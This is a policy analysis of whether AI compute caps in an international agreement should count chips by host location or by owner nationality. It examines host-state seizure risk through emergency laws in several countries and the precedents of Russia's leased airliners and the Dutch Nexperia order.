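# Host-state seizure risk as an argument for counting AI compute by location

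## Why location and ownership give different national totals

AI compute is the computing power used to research, train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialized processors known as AI chips, accelerators or GPUs. These chips differ a good deal in speed, so a plain count of them is a poor measure of computing power. The research organization Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip, in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the figure for the H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit does not account for differences in real performance between tasks.

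The chips run in data centers, buildings full of servers with heavy power and cooling equipment. Epoch AI treats neighboring buildings as one AI data center if they run hardware for AI and share either a hardware owner or a facility operator. One company may own the chips while another runs the site, and either or both may come from outside the country where the site is located.

Several groups have proposed international agreements to prevent catastrophes from the most advanced AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals and notes that they rely largely on control of hardware. Inspectors can observe and measure chips in ways they cannot with data or algorithms. The supply chain is also narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company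 ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. An agency could therefore, in principle, track each new chip from the factory to the data center where it runs.

An agreement that capped each country's AI chips would also need a rule for which country each chip counts toward. The total assigned to a country under that rule is its compute account. Chips located in their owner's country count toward that country. But a cap need not force companies to bring their chips home from abroad. For example, the draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would leave large data centers in place and in private hands, under monitoring. The rule would then have to specify whether foreign-owned chips count toward the host country's account or the owner's.

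### One data center, two possible accounts

Suppose an American company owns 100,000 H100-equivalents in a data center in Norway, and a Norwegian firm runs the site. Norway is the host state, the country where the data center is located. The United States is the home state, the country of the company that owns the chips. The Norwegian firm is the operator. Location-based counting adds the 100,000 H100-equivalents to Norway's total, while ownership-based counting adds them to the US total.

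Suppose that Norwegian companies own another 50,000 in Norway, and that the United States has 15 million at home. All these figures are invented, though the American one is roughly the right size. Norway's total is 150,000 counted by location and 50,000 counted by ownership, while the American total changes by less than one percent. The choice of rule therefore barely changes the largest holder's total, but it can triple a small host's total or reduce it to zero.

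Each rule has a basis in one of two principles of international law, which Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) set out in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* The territorial principle lets a state claim jurisdiction over what happens on its soil, and the nationality principle lets it claim jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies, even for what they do abroad. These claims can overlap, and a claim alone does not give a government control. Its ability to restrict the use of a data center depends, in their account, on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing agreements.

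### How large the gap is

Measurements so far count cloud regions, money or chips. Each comes closer than the last to what a compute account would need, but none is sufficient.

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a study that researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities posted in June 2025, provides the most useful scheme. It breaks a country's hold on AI compute into three levels: how much of it is on the country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the vendors that supply their chips. The researchers applied the scheme to nine large public cloud providers, which rent out computing power on demand. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 225 cloud regions (clusters of large connected data centers). Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI chips. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries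 had AI regions run by a domestic provider.

Counting by location credits the other countries among the 33 with some compute, while counting by ownership credits them with none, at least in this census. Including the smaller local providers that the researchers left out would make the difference less stark.

However, a cloud region is a poor unit for a treaty because regions differ enormously in size. The United States had 26 of the 132 AI regions, or about a fifth, but *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts its share of actual computing power at around 75% in 2025, with 14% in China and less than 5% in the European Union. Providers disclose little about the size of each region. For an earlier census, reported in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed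 ten experts, three of them from the big cloud companies, and none would or could say how many chips any region held.

The third level, the chip vendor, would be useless as a counting rule because it would assign nearly all compute outside China to the United States. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed chips in every AI project for which they could identify the chips. National data centers also depend on American technology. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes them as moving a country's exposure from one layer of that technology to another. The vendor's nationality does matter to whether a host state could keep seized chips running.

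Richardson and colleagues come closer to measuring the size of the gap because they weight data centers by dollar value. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute" projects. They checked the sources by hand and turned to Google and industry databases when Perplexity returned nothing clear. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion, none of them in the United States. The question's wording probably favors projects that a government has announced or endorsed over ordinary commercial ones. The data also predate the large Gulf deals of 2025.

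US companies operated 18% of the projects, and these projects held 48% of the investment value. American firms run the expensive sites. Among projects with reported AI applications their share was 27% by number and 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects and 5% of the value, but nearly all of that value lay inside China, and only 1% of the total was Chinese-run and abroad. (This affects one of the paper's headline figures. The authors say that foreign companies operated about 53% of the value, which adds the American 48% to the whole Chinese 5%. Without the Chinese firms at home, the foreign share is about 49%.)

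The main gap in the dataset is missing operator data. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which carried 36% of the value. US firms had about 75% of the value with a known operator. Their share of the total would stay at 48% if none of the unidentified operators were American and rise to 84% if all of them were. Richardson and colleagues suspect that many of these projects are planned sites whose developers had not yet named an operator, so the true US share could well be above 48%, though how far above is unknown.

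Investment value is also a weak proxy for chips. The authors assume that a dollar buys the same computing power everywhere, but they list reasons why it does not, such as bulk discounts and differences in construction costs. Many projects had no public investment figure. The larger problem for counting AI chips is that the sample mixes AI sites with ordinary data centers, such as a government data center for tax records, which may hold few AI chips or none. The proxy is decent for a purpose-built AI site, where most of the spending goes to equipment that costs much the same worldwide. According to Bank of America research cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of capital spending in current data centers.

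With those warnings, the dataset allows a rough estimate of how far the rules diverge. Richardson and colleagues take a market estimate that 54% of the world's data center capacity stands in the United States and add the US-operated part of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

So the United States goes from 54% by location to 76% by location and operator together. The 54% comes from a count of large cloud data centers in general. With the Carnegie share for AI compute, and the 56% that Richardson and colleagues found for AI projects, the same sum gives

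0.75 + (0.25 × 0.56) = 0.89

The American total then rises by 14 points instead of 22, but the combined total of every other country falls by more than half, from 25% to 11%. The inputs come from different years and samples, so these figures are approximate, but the direction of the change is reasonably reliable.

A rule based on ownership would need figures on who owns the chips, because operators do not always own the chips they run. The best data come from Epoch AI, which estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone held about a quarter of the world total, the equivalent of around 5 million H100s. All Chinese companies together held just over 5%.

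China's share is 14% by location in the Carnegie data and 5% by ownership in Epoch AI's. The gap probably arises because the two sources measure different things, rather than because foreigners own most of the AI chips in China. The Carnegie share describes large clusters, while Epoch AI adds up sales of the leading chips and leaves out those smuggled into China. The United States' ownership share of 71% is a minimum, because it leaves out other American owners such as the cloud company CoreWeave.

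The ownership data also do not show where the chips are. Epoch AI puts location outside the scope of that project and notes that American cloud companies fairly often build abroad. A separate database lists individual sites, using satellite images and permits, but Epoch AI estimates that it covered 46% of the world's AI compute as of December 3, 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%, and most of its sites are American. Analysts currently know more about who owns the world's AI chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a named company (these appear to be H100-equivalents rather than physical chips), and a further 1.12 million to China. An agreement could improve the location data by making its members declare their sites.

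The term "owner" is imprecise. A technology company may hold a data center jointly with a developer and outside investors, or pledge the chips as collateral for a loan. Epoch AI assigns such chips by informally judging who controls them. That is reasonable for research, but a treaty would need a definition that lawyers could apply.

### The seizure argument

One might count compute by location for several reasons. A host can tax a data center, inspect it and set rules for it, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, and it can bargain more easily with a company that has sunk capital into the country than with one that serves it from another continent. The seizure argument is more specific and concerns a crisis in which the host stops bargaining and takes the chips.

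1. The host state can take the chips, because they stand within reach of its courts, police and army.
2. In a crisis it might do so.
3. The chips would then work for it. Its people could keep them running and put them to uses that matter.
4. Legal and technical safeguards would not stop it. These include investment treaties, under which a foreign owner can claim compensation; data embassies, which are data centers that the host has promised not to enter or search; agreements on who operates the site; and locks in the hardware.
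5. A limit on AI chips should count what a state can quickly command, and not only what it uses today.

Hence the chips belong on the host's account, whoever owns them.

The first four premises are claims of fact. Together they amount to a claim that the host has latent control, meaning it could take over chips it does not now use or direct. The fifth is a claim about what limits are for. It appeals to people who fear breakout, a rapid move past an agreed limit using capacity already at hand. If a country stays within its limit on paper while a million foreign-owned chips run on its territory, the other parties may reasonably wonder how much the limit protects them. Someone who thinks a limit should govern present use, and that inspectors would notice a seizure in time to respond, can accept all four factual premises and still reject the conclusion.

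The argument has two gaps. First, its factual premises can be partly true, since a host might be able to run a third of the chips for six months, but a national total either includes a chip or leaves it out. Second, the premises support adding the chips to the host's total but do not support removing them from the home state's. If the home state can also command the chips quickly through its power over the company, the fifth premise implies that they belong in its total too.

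Under the rival view, chips count toward the country of whoever directs their use. The owner of a foreign data center already controls it, whereas the host state does not ordinarily choose which models run there and may never seize it. The owner's home state also has legal power over the owner's operations abroad. The United States and China, among others, have passed laws that oblige their companies to hand over data to the government wherever the companies store it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a host does not automatically control the models on its soil, and that an AI system falls behind without regular updates from its provider. Applied strictly, however, this view does not support counting by ownership either, because the user of a chip may not be its owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic were using about 1.7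 million and 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and reports that they own very little of this hardware. They rent most of it from American cloud companies, so the user and the owner have the same home state. But when a Chinese developer rents American-owned chips in a third country, counting by user, by owner and by location assigns the chips to three different countries.

### Who has raised the risk

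The policy literature mentions the possibility of seizure mostly in passing. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced deals to supply large numbers of AI chips to the Gulf states. *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, an article in the online law and security forum Just Security, considered how leverage between the two sides might shift as the chips arrived. If the Gulf states decided that Washington was not keeping its word, or that AI had become too important to leave to others, they could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers, or "even try to seize control of the chips." The article presents seizure as the extreme option and does not explain how it would work.

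Some less democratic countries host large data centers built by companies from democracies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the governments of these countries "could in principle expropriate the datacenters" and use the AI inside for their own ends. He ranked this well below the danger from China because he thought such countries could run advanced AI at scale but could not develop it further. In a footnote, he added that these sites pose little risk unless they are very large, and that some may help democracies compete. Amodei has a stake in the matter, since Anthropic had already called for keeping chips in democratic countries.

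Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) is the fullest treatment of host-state power. It is a scoping paper, published in August at the start of a nine-month research project, and it describes two relevant risks. The first is jurisdiction. A data center abroad operates under local law, and the host may have lawful powers to make a company disclose data or alter its operations. The paper includes close allies in this concern, since their legal and intelligence systems do not always match American interests. The second risk is long-term dependency. If much of the American AI industry came to rely on foreign sites, the hosts could gain what the paper calls "structural leverage" over American decisions. They could use it in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis, and the cost of moving would make it hard to undo. According to the paper, the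 severity of these risks will probably vary with who operates the site, what runs there and how closely the host sides with the United States.

A host can hurt the home state badly by threatening to cut the power to a data center, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare the position of a bloc of such hosts to that of OPEC, the oil producers' group. But this leverage differs from seizure, because cutting the power reduces the compute the home state can use without giving the host any. It therefore doesn't support the premise that the chips would work for the host. The paper's opening example, the Iranian drone strikes of March 2026 that damaged three Amazon facilities in the Gulf region, is even less like seizure, because the attacker was not the host and took nothing.

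These authors write about the security of the United States and its democratic partners, specifically where American companies should build and what the US government should ask for in return. None of them proposes a rule for counting chips under a treaty or estimates how likely a seizure is. Their work supports the premise that a host might seize compute only by showing that informed people consider it possible.

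## What a host state may legally take

The seizure argument begins with the host state's power over things on its territory. A state may make rules that its companies must follow abroad, but international law generally lets it enforce them only on its own territory. Its police, bailiffs and soldiers may not act in another country without that country's consent. In the Norwegian example, the US government can order the American owner to ignore the Norwegian government and can punish the owner at home for disobeying. But it cannot lawfully send marshals to guard the building, whereas Norway can send police there the same day.

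The host state's advantage covers the chips, the building and the people on site, but not engineers who administer the machines from California or passwords stored there. The host also needs a basis in its own law, since its courts may stop an official who acts without one.

Assessing a host's legal power over a site means identifying the companies involved, what the government would do to them, which statute allows it, who can invoke that statute and how quickly, and what the owner gets in return. Identifying the companies matters more than it may seem, because an order addressed to the wrong partner may achieve little. Richardson and colleagues found that more than two thirds of the data center projects in their sample were collaborations with a foreign government or company.

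### Four ways to take control

Requisition is compulsory use. The state decides what the chips do, but the owner keeps title and in principle later gets the chips back with compensation. Norway, for example, would order the local operator to stop the American company's jobs and run the government's instead. Requisition can be quick because emergency statutes often let officials act first and settle compensation afterwards. It also fits the seizure argument best, because a government that wants the output of 100,000 H100-equivalents for six months doesn't need to own them.

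Expropriation transfers title to the state, or leaves the owner with a title worth almost nothing. The state can then use the chips as any owner would, sell them, or move them to a military base. Some governments can expropriate overnight by decree. Where the law requires a special act of parliament or a court's approval, the process may take months, so a government that needs the chips sooner would do better to requisition them first. A long requisition can have much the same effect as expropriation, because AI chips age quickly and an owner who gets them back after four years may have lost most of their value.

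Under forced administration, the state intervenes in how a company is run instead of seizing its property. The shareholders keep their shares, but the state appoints a manager or gives itself a veto over decisions. Russia put the local subsidiaries of Danone and Carlsberg under "temporary management" in 2023 (Kwiatkowski, *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*, 2026), and the Dutch government took a veto over decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025. A state can do this by decree in a day, and the staff and supply contracts stay in place, at least at first.

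Forced administration gives the administrator only the rights the company had. If the Norwegian operator only houses and maintains the American chips, an administrator would control physical access, the cooling and the technicians, but would have no right to run anything on the machines. To gain that right through administration, Norway would need to take over a local subsidiary of the owner, and the subsidiary, not its American parent, would have to hold the chips. An owner that expects trouble can structure its companies to prevent this. It cannot avoid requisition that way, because requisition applies to the equipment regardless of which company holds it.

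A government can also give orders without taking over title or management. It may require a data center to serve certain customers first, forbid the owner to ship hardware out of the country, or decide how much electricity the site receives. The owner still decides how to use any capacity the order leaves free. Regulators who already have the necessary powers may be able to issue such orders within hours.

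These orders differ in what they give the host. Priority use gives it computing, and the foreign company's own engineers do the work. A ban on removing hardware gives it nothing at first but keeps the chips within reach for a later requisition. Control of the power supply only lets it threaten to cut off electricity. Some orders destroy capacity. According to A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*, the European Commission proposed in January 2026 to keep components from designated high-risk suppliers out of the key assets of data center operators and other essential entities. Operators might have to phase out parts already installed, and a breach could cost up to 7% of worldwide turnover. If the Commission designated a maker of AI chips, such an order could strip a data center of its chips without giving any European government more of them.

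When counting compute, the legal form of a host state's action matters less than who ends up directing the chips. Requisition and expropriation both let the host direct the hardware. Forced administration does so only if the host picks the right company. Of the lesser orders, only priority use adds to the host's available compute.

### What customary law requires

Customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty, permits a state to take foreign-owned property if the taking serves a public purpose, does not discriminate, follows due process and comes with compensation.

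A host in a real emergency would easily meet the public-purpose condition by citing national defense or the computing needs of hospitals and banks. Discrimination is harder to judge. A decree that named only American companies would invite a charge of discrimination. One covering all large data centers would look neutral, but it could still fall almost entirely on one nationality. In a comparison of American and Chinese operators, Richardson and colleagues found 26 countries where all the investment value they could link to an operator came from American ones. In such a country, a rule for all large AI sites might in practice apply only to American sites. Whether that counts as discrimination would depend on the government's reasons and on how it treated comparable local property.

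Due process means, roughly, that the state follows its own law, gives reasons and lets the owner challenge the decision before an impartial body. A hearing is not always required beforehand. In an emergency, the government may have been using the chips for weeks before the owner can challenge the decision.

States have argued about compensation for most of a century. The United States has long insisted on "prompt, adequate and effective" payment, while the UN General Assembly in 1962 chose the looser word "appropriate". The difference could be large for AI chips. The purchase price of a two-year-old chip is a poor measure of its worth to a company that can't buy a replacement during a shortage, and neither figure includes the value of an interrupted training run.

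These conditions regulate the power to take property but do not remove it. A host that meets them acts lawfully and owes compensation. One that violates them owes reparation and may face a claim from the owner's government, but it still has the chips. An investment treaty may improve the owner's chance of being paid, but it would not return the hardware in time to matter. A government that depends on foreign investment may well hold back to avoid paying compensation and damaging its reputation. That is a reason to think seizure less likely, but the host would still have the power to do it.

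### What the emergency statutes cover

International law leaves the details to national statutes, which differ mainly in what triggers them and in how well their wording fits a data center. Many were written with trucks, ships and factories in mind.

#### United Kingdom

The UK is a useful test because it is both a close ally of the United States and a host state. Microsoft, Google and Nvidia have announced major investments there, according to A&O Shearman. Under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, the government may make regulations in an emergency, and these can provide for "the requisition or confiscation of property (with or without compensation)". An emergency includes war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security, as well as events that threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment.

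That phrase covers chips, with no exception for foreign owners. The Act does not mention computing services in the same clause, but emergency regulations may contain any provision that an Act of Parliament could make. They can make disobedience a criminal offence, and can set aside or change existing statutes. A minister could therefore use them to make a cloud provider serve public bodies first, or to stop an owner from exporting its servers.

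The Act also requires whoever makes the regulations to declare that they are appropriate to the emergency, proportionate to it and compatible with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. Those rights protect the possessions of people and companies, including foreign ones, so the government usually could not defend in court everything that the words "without compensation" appear to allow. The UK Government's 2022 review of the Act describes the regulations as temporary special legislation for the most serious emergencies. The government would find it hard to use these powers to gain a lasting advantage in AI, and much easier to use them to keep essential services running through a war.

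#### China

China's statute is the most detailed and the newest of the group. Its legislature revised the National Defense Mobilization Law on August 28, 2026, for the first time since 2010, and the new text took effect on October 1. As translated in China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026), the law defines mobilization as measures that ensure a rapid shift from peace to war and "convert economic and social strength into national defense capabilities".

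Articles 13 and 14 of China's National Defense Mobilization Law, printed in full in People's Daily's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), determine how quickly the state can act. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on mobilization when something threatens the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests". If the threat is direct and requires an immediate response, the State Council (the cabinet) and the Central Military Commission can take the necessary measures at once, without waiting for the Standing Committee's decision, and report to it at the same time.

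The law does not define "development interests". Kwiatkowski thinks the term is vague enough to cover sanctions or export controls. If so, an American ban on chip sales could be grounds for taking American chips.

The draft revision of April 2026, which the website NPC Observer hosts, is the clearest source on what officials may take. It defined civil resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organizations or individuals "own or use" for production, services or daily life. Servers are plainly equipment, and the word "use" covers chips that a Chinese operator rents from a foreign owner.

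Under the draft, a military unit may request property once the state has ordered mobilization, if state reserves cannot meet the need in time. A government at county level or above then organizes the requisition, registers the property and gives the holder a receipt. Officials may have the property altered to military specifications, but afterwards they must return it in working order and pay for direct losses. If a company refuses, the authorities set a deadline, then compel it to comply and may fine it. The requirement about reserves would protect a chip owner only if the state kept a large stock of unused AI chips, which seems unlikely.

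The final law keeps much of this. In November 2026, the *Yangtse Evening Post* reported on a lecture in Nanjing where local mobilization officials explained the law to company managers and others. The state may take equipment and premises, but household necessities and the essentials of nurseries, care homes and similar institutions are exempt. Owners get receipts, compensation and the return of requisitioned goods.

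Between April and August, however, the drafters added expropriation to a chapter that had covered only requisition. Expropriation lets the state keep property that it could only borrow under requisition. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* reports that the Institute for the Study of War treats this as a broader power over civilian firms and assets. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources in Case of War* (2026) mentions only temporary use with compensation, which no longer fits the chapter's title. Article 51 of the separate National Defense Law already let the state "expropriate or requisition" equipment and facilities for mobilization, according to China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020). The revision copied that power into the statute that officials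 would work from.

Kwiatkowski finds no exception in the law for foreign-invested companies and notes that the duty to accept a taking, in Article 64, applies to every organization. The Japanese news agency Kyodo, in a report relayed by InfoQuest in October 2026, also expects the duty to comply to apply to foreign private companies. Both rely on the wording of the law rather than on a case in which Beijing has used it.

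The law applies less directly to computing services. In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Hoffman shows that the draft extended the old duties of stockpiling and priority supply to data and software, and argues that Chinese AI models now count as mobilizable assets. The priority supply duty applies to companies that provide energy, equipment, technology, data or software to firms engaged in military research, production or maintenance. A cloud company with a weapons developer among its customers would have to serve that customer first. The draft did not list computing power, but it allowed the state, during mobilization, to control telecommunications, information networks and energy supply, to restrict the movement of goods into and out of an area, and to take "other" special measures as needed. Together, these provisions cover all three of the orders short of taking.

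Preparation in peacetime also makes seizure faster. Under Article 26 of the final law, the authorities survey the country's mobilization potential, and those they survey must answer truthfully and on time. Beijing can therefore learn which companies hold useful equipment well before it needs the equipment.

The National Defense Law provides for "fair and reasonable" compensation, but only for direct economic losses, which would probably exclude the profits a company could have earned with its chips. A sentence in the 2010 mobilization law provided for the state to pay for converting civilian assets to military use, but Kwiatkowski reports that it has disappeared.

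*Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), from the Warsaw-based Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW), places the revision within China's long-term preparation for possible conflict with the United States. It finds no sign that the changes are part of preparations for an offensive in the near future, so it would be a mistake to read them as a plan for imminent seizures. Chinese specialists also doubt that legal power alone is enough. Domino Theory quotes an article from the Beijing defense think tank Dong Fang Hong, which argues that civilian resources the state cannot quickly identify, organize and allocate are "just potential resources and not actual defense capabilities". This is a direct objection to counting everything a state could legally take as though it already had it.

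Whether compute is counted by location or by owner matters little for China, because most AI chips there probably have Chinese owners. China's law is more useful as an example of what a thorough host state could enact.

#### United States and Russia

American law relies heavily on priority orders. *Industrial mobilization* (PolicyRisk, 2026) summarizes Section 4882 of Title 10 of the US Code, which applies during a war or when one is about to start. The president, acting through the head of a department, can order a person or factory to make products or materials that the person or factory usually makes or could make, and to put that work ahead of other orders. The section's heading also includes the words "possession of manufacturing plants".

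A power that applies to any person or factory would offer a foreign owner little protection, but its wording suits a steelworks better than a data center. Government lawyers would have to argue that a building full of processors manufactures a product, and a judge might not agree. The better-known Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the government put its own orders first. The revision that Davidson (2026) proposed to Congress in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* would keep "Priorities and Allocations" as the heading of the act's first title. An order under this kind of power could give the government computing capacity while the foreign owner kept its staff and legal ownership of the data center.

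Russia's 1997 mobilization law sets duties for organizations "irrespective of patterns of ownership". The phrase is probably more about state versus private property than about foreign ownership. Still, a foreign company's Russian subsidiary is an organization in Russia and would need an express exemption to avoid these duties.

### Applying the test to another host

British, Chinese, American and Russian law all give the government some power over private industry in a crisis, and none of the powers described above exempts foreign owners. These laws are poor evidence of similar powers elsewhere, including in the Gulf states, where Just Security set its seizure scenario, because each country has its own emergency law. A host may also have made promises to a particular investor that its general statutes do not mention.

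Readers can fill in the table for any host and site, using the British and Chinese columns as examples. The last row has no general answer because it depends on the contracts and company structure at the site. It is also the row most likely to change the result.

| Question | United Kingdom | China | Host to be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the power? | War, terrorism or another event that threatens serious damage | A threat to sovereignty, unity, territory, security or development interests | |
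| Who can act, and how fast? | The government, once it has made emergency regulations | The Standing Committee; under direct threat, the State Council and Central Military Commission at once | |
| Which acts does the law allow? | Requisition and confiscation by name; others through regulations | Requisition, expropriation, priority supply and control of key sectors | |
| Does it cover foreign-owned equipment? | Yes, with no exception in the clause on property | Yes, with no exception for foreign companies | |
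| Does it cover computing services? | Yes, if the regulations provide for it | In part, through data, software, energy and networks | |
| What does the owner get? | No guarantee in the clause itself, but Convention rights apply | Return after requisition, and payment for direct losses | |
| Which company must obey, and can it run the chips? | Depends on the site | Depends on the site | |

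## When states have taken foreign property in a crisis

A government can suddenly use a power it has left unused for decades. On September 30, 2025, the Netherlands invoked its Goods Availability Act against the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia. It had last used the Act in 1952, according to the Dutch government (2025). A forecaster who relied on that record would have put the risk close to zero the day before.

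The seizure argument depends only on the premise that a host might act in a crisis. Nexperia and Russia's retention of foreign-owned airliners in 2022 are two recent tests of that premise. Neither case involved AI chips, and no host government is known to have seized a foreign-owned AI cluster. But both cases are well documented and show what pushed each government to act, how quickly it moved and what the owners got back.

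### Russia's leased airliners

Before the invasion of Ukraine, Russian airlines rented much of their fleet from foreign leasing companies such as AerCap of Ireland and Dubai Aerospace Enterprise. In *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims*, a judgment on a London insurance dispute, Mr Justice Butcher (2025) reconstructs day by day what happened after the invasion. He cites a Russian government plan that put the passenger fleet at 1,160 aircraft in April 2022, about 700 of them leased from abroad. Foreign-made aircraft carried about 95% of passenger traffic.

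The government acted because it was about to lose these aircraft. The European Union had banned leasing aircraft to Russian companies, effective March 28, 2022, and the owners began terminating leases in early March. The transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, later told a parliamentary committee that trains could not cover a country of 17 million square kilometers, and that giving up the aircraft would leave Russia without aviation.

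Russia took the foreign-leased aircraft quickly. President Putin signed a decree on March 8 that allowed export bans, the government added aircraft and engines to the list on March 9, and the ban took effect on March 10, two weeks after the invasion. Customs officers enforced it with help from the border service and the national guard. On March 14 a new law let the Russian authorities certify foreign-leased aircraft as airworthy, and the rules that followed let airlines register them in Russia without the owner's consent. By March 22, according to Savelyev, Russia had moved almost 800 aircraft to its own register. The export ban was due to expire at the end of 2022, but the government extended it twice, the second time to the end of 2025.

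Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm that acted for some of the owners, says Russia kept more than 400 foreign-leased aircraft. The firm's count differs from the minister's, probably because they were counting different groups of aircraft.

Legally, Russia's decisive act was only a ban on removing equipment. The ban still gave Russia a working fleet because its airlines already had the aircraft, pilots and mechanics. The closest parallel in computing is a data center where a local firm runs chips owned by a foreign company. The host state could keep those chips running by banning their export and letting the local firm ignore the owner's termination notice. The same ban would achieve much less at a site that the owner's engineers run from abroad.

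In March, Savelyev told the committee that the aircraft could not go to the West for maintenance because "we took someone else's property". But in June he said on television that Russia had expropriated nothing, since the airlines were still paying rent in rubles into special accounts at the central bank. Both descriptions are partly accurate, because the state never took title to the aircraft but the owners could not get them back.

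A few owners were quick or lucky enough to recover their aircraft. AerCap recovered aircraft that airlines flew to Turkey on March 6 and to Egypt on March 7, and Dubai Aerospace Enterprise got one back from Mexico City. Another Dubai Aerospace aircraft landed in Hong Kong on March 8 but flew home to Russia the next day. Savelyev said that Russia had lost 78 of its 1,367 aircraft in this way. The owner of a data center could delete its models and cancel passwords in two weeks, but it could hardly unplug, pack and ship 100,000 chips through the host's customs in that time.

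Most of the compensation came late and through insurance. The trial in London covered 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, with an insured value of more than $4.5 billion, according to a summary from the High Court of England and Wales (2025). The insurers disputed whether the Russian airlines had chosen to keep the aircraft or the state had made them, because the answer determined which insurers had to pay. On June 11, 2025, more than three years after the event, Mr Justice Butcher ruled that the export ban had caused the loss and that the owners could recover from their war-risk insurers.

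AerCap's share was about $1 billion, as Aviation Week reported in *AerCap Wins Mega Claim Against War Risk Insurers*. The company had claimed more than $2 billion under a different part of its cover. It had also received $572 million that January to settle claims over aircraft at two Russian airlines, Ural and S7. In September 2022, the newspaper Kommersant reported that the Russian government had offered airlines 15-year loans at 1.5% interest to buy aircraft from their owners.

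The London barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025) noted after the judgment that most of the aircraft were still in Russia carrying passengers. An owner can recover a large part of an asset's value while the host state keeps full use of it. Only the host's use matters for a limit on AI chips.

### The Dutch order over Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its headquarters are in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, but most of its production is elsewhere. Factories in Germany and the United Kingdom process the silicon wafers, and plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut, package and test the chips. The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia through a subsidiary, Yuching Holding.

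The Dutch government gave its reasons in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025). The minister, Vincent Karremans, wrote that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving production equipment, money and technology to a foreign company he controlled. The letter also said that Zhang planned to close or shrink the European sites, which could have left Europe short of the chips in an emergency. Here too, the government feared that something its industry relied on was about to leave.

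Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn't Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov't Lifting Order* reports that the September 30 order barred Nexperia and 30 of its subsidiaries, branches and offices from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. The order did not transfer any property. Karremans insisted that it was not a takeover, since the state could only block harmful decisions and normal production had to continue.

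Wingtech lost control through a court instead. On October 1, some of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes inside companies, to investigate the firm. On October 7 the court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a casting vote and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. The government describes the two proceedings as legally separate, although the state joined the court case to explain its order. The distinction made little difference to Wingtech, which went from running the company to holding a single vote within a week.

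The Dutch government publicly announced the order almost two weeks after issuing it, in *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). A treaty that relies on a prompt response to seizures would have to allow for a host state that acts without announcing it at first.

China imposed export controls on Nexperia's Chinese sites on October 4, before the announcement, and the resulting shortage stopped production at some of the company's customers. The Netherlands had secured Nexperia's headquarters, but the company's main packaging plant was in Dongguan, in its owner's country. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments had come from that plant, the head of the company's Chinese unit said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

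Karremans suspended the order on November 19, after 50 days. He pointed out that China was again licensing exports, that the court's measures remained in force, and that the conduct that had worried him had stopped. Nexperia still had to report any transfer of equipment or knowledge between its sites.

The suspension did not return control of Nexperia to Wingtech. In February 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. The court denied in *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* that it had expropriated the shares, since Yuching still owned them and had only lost its voting majority while the case lasted. It also found that Nexperia had split between its Chinese divisions and its European and Southeast Asian ones.

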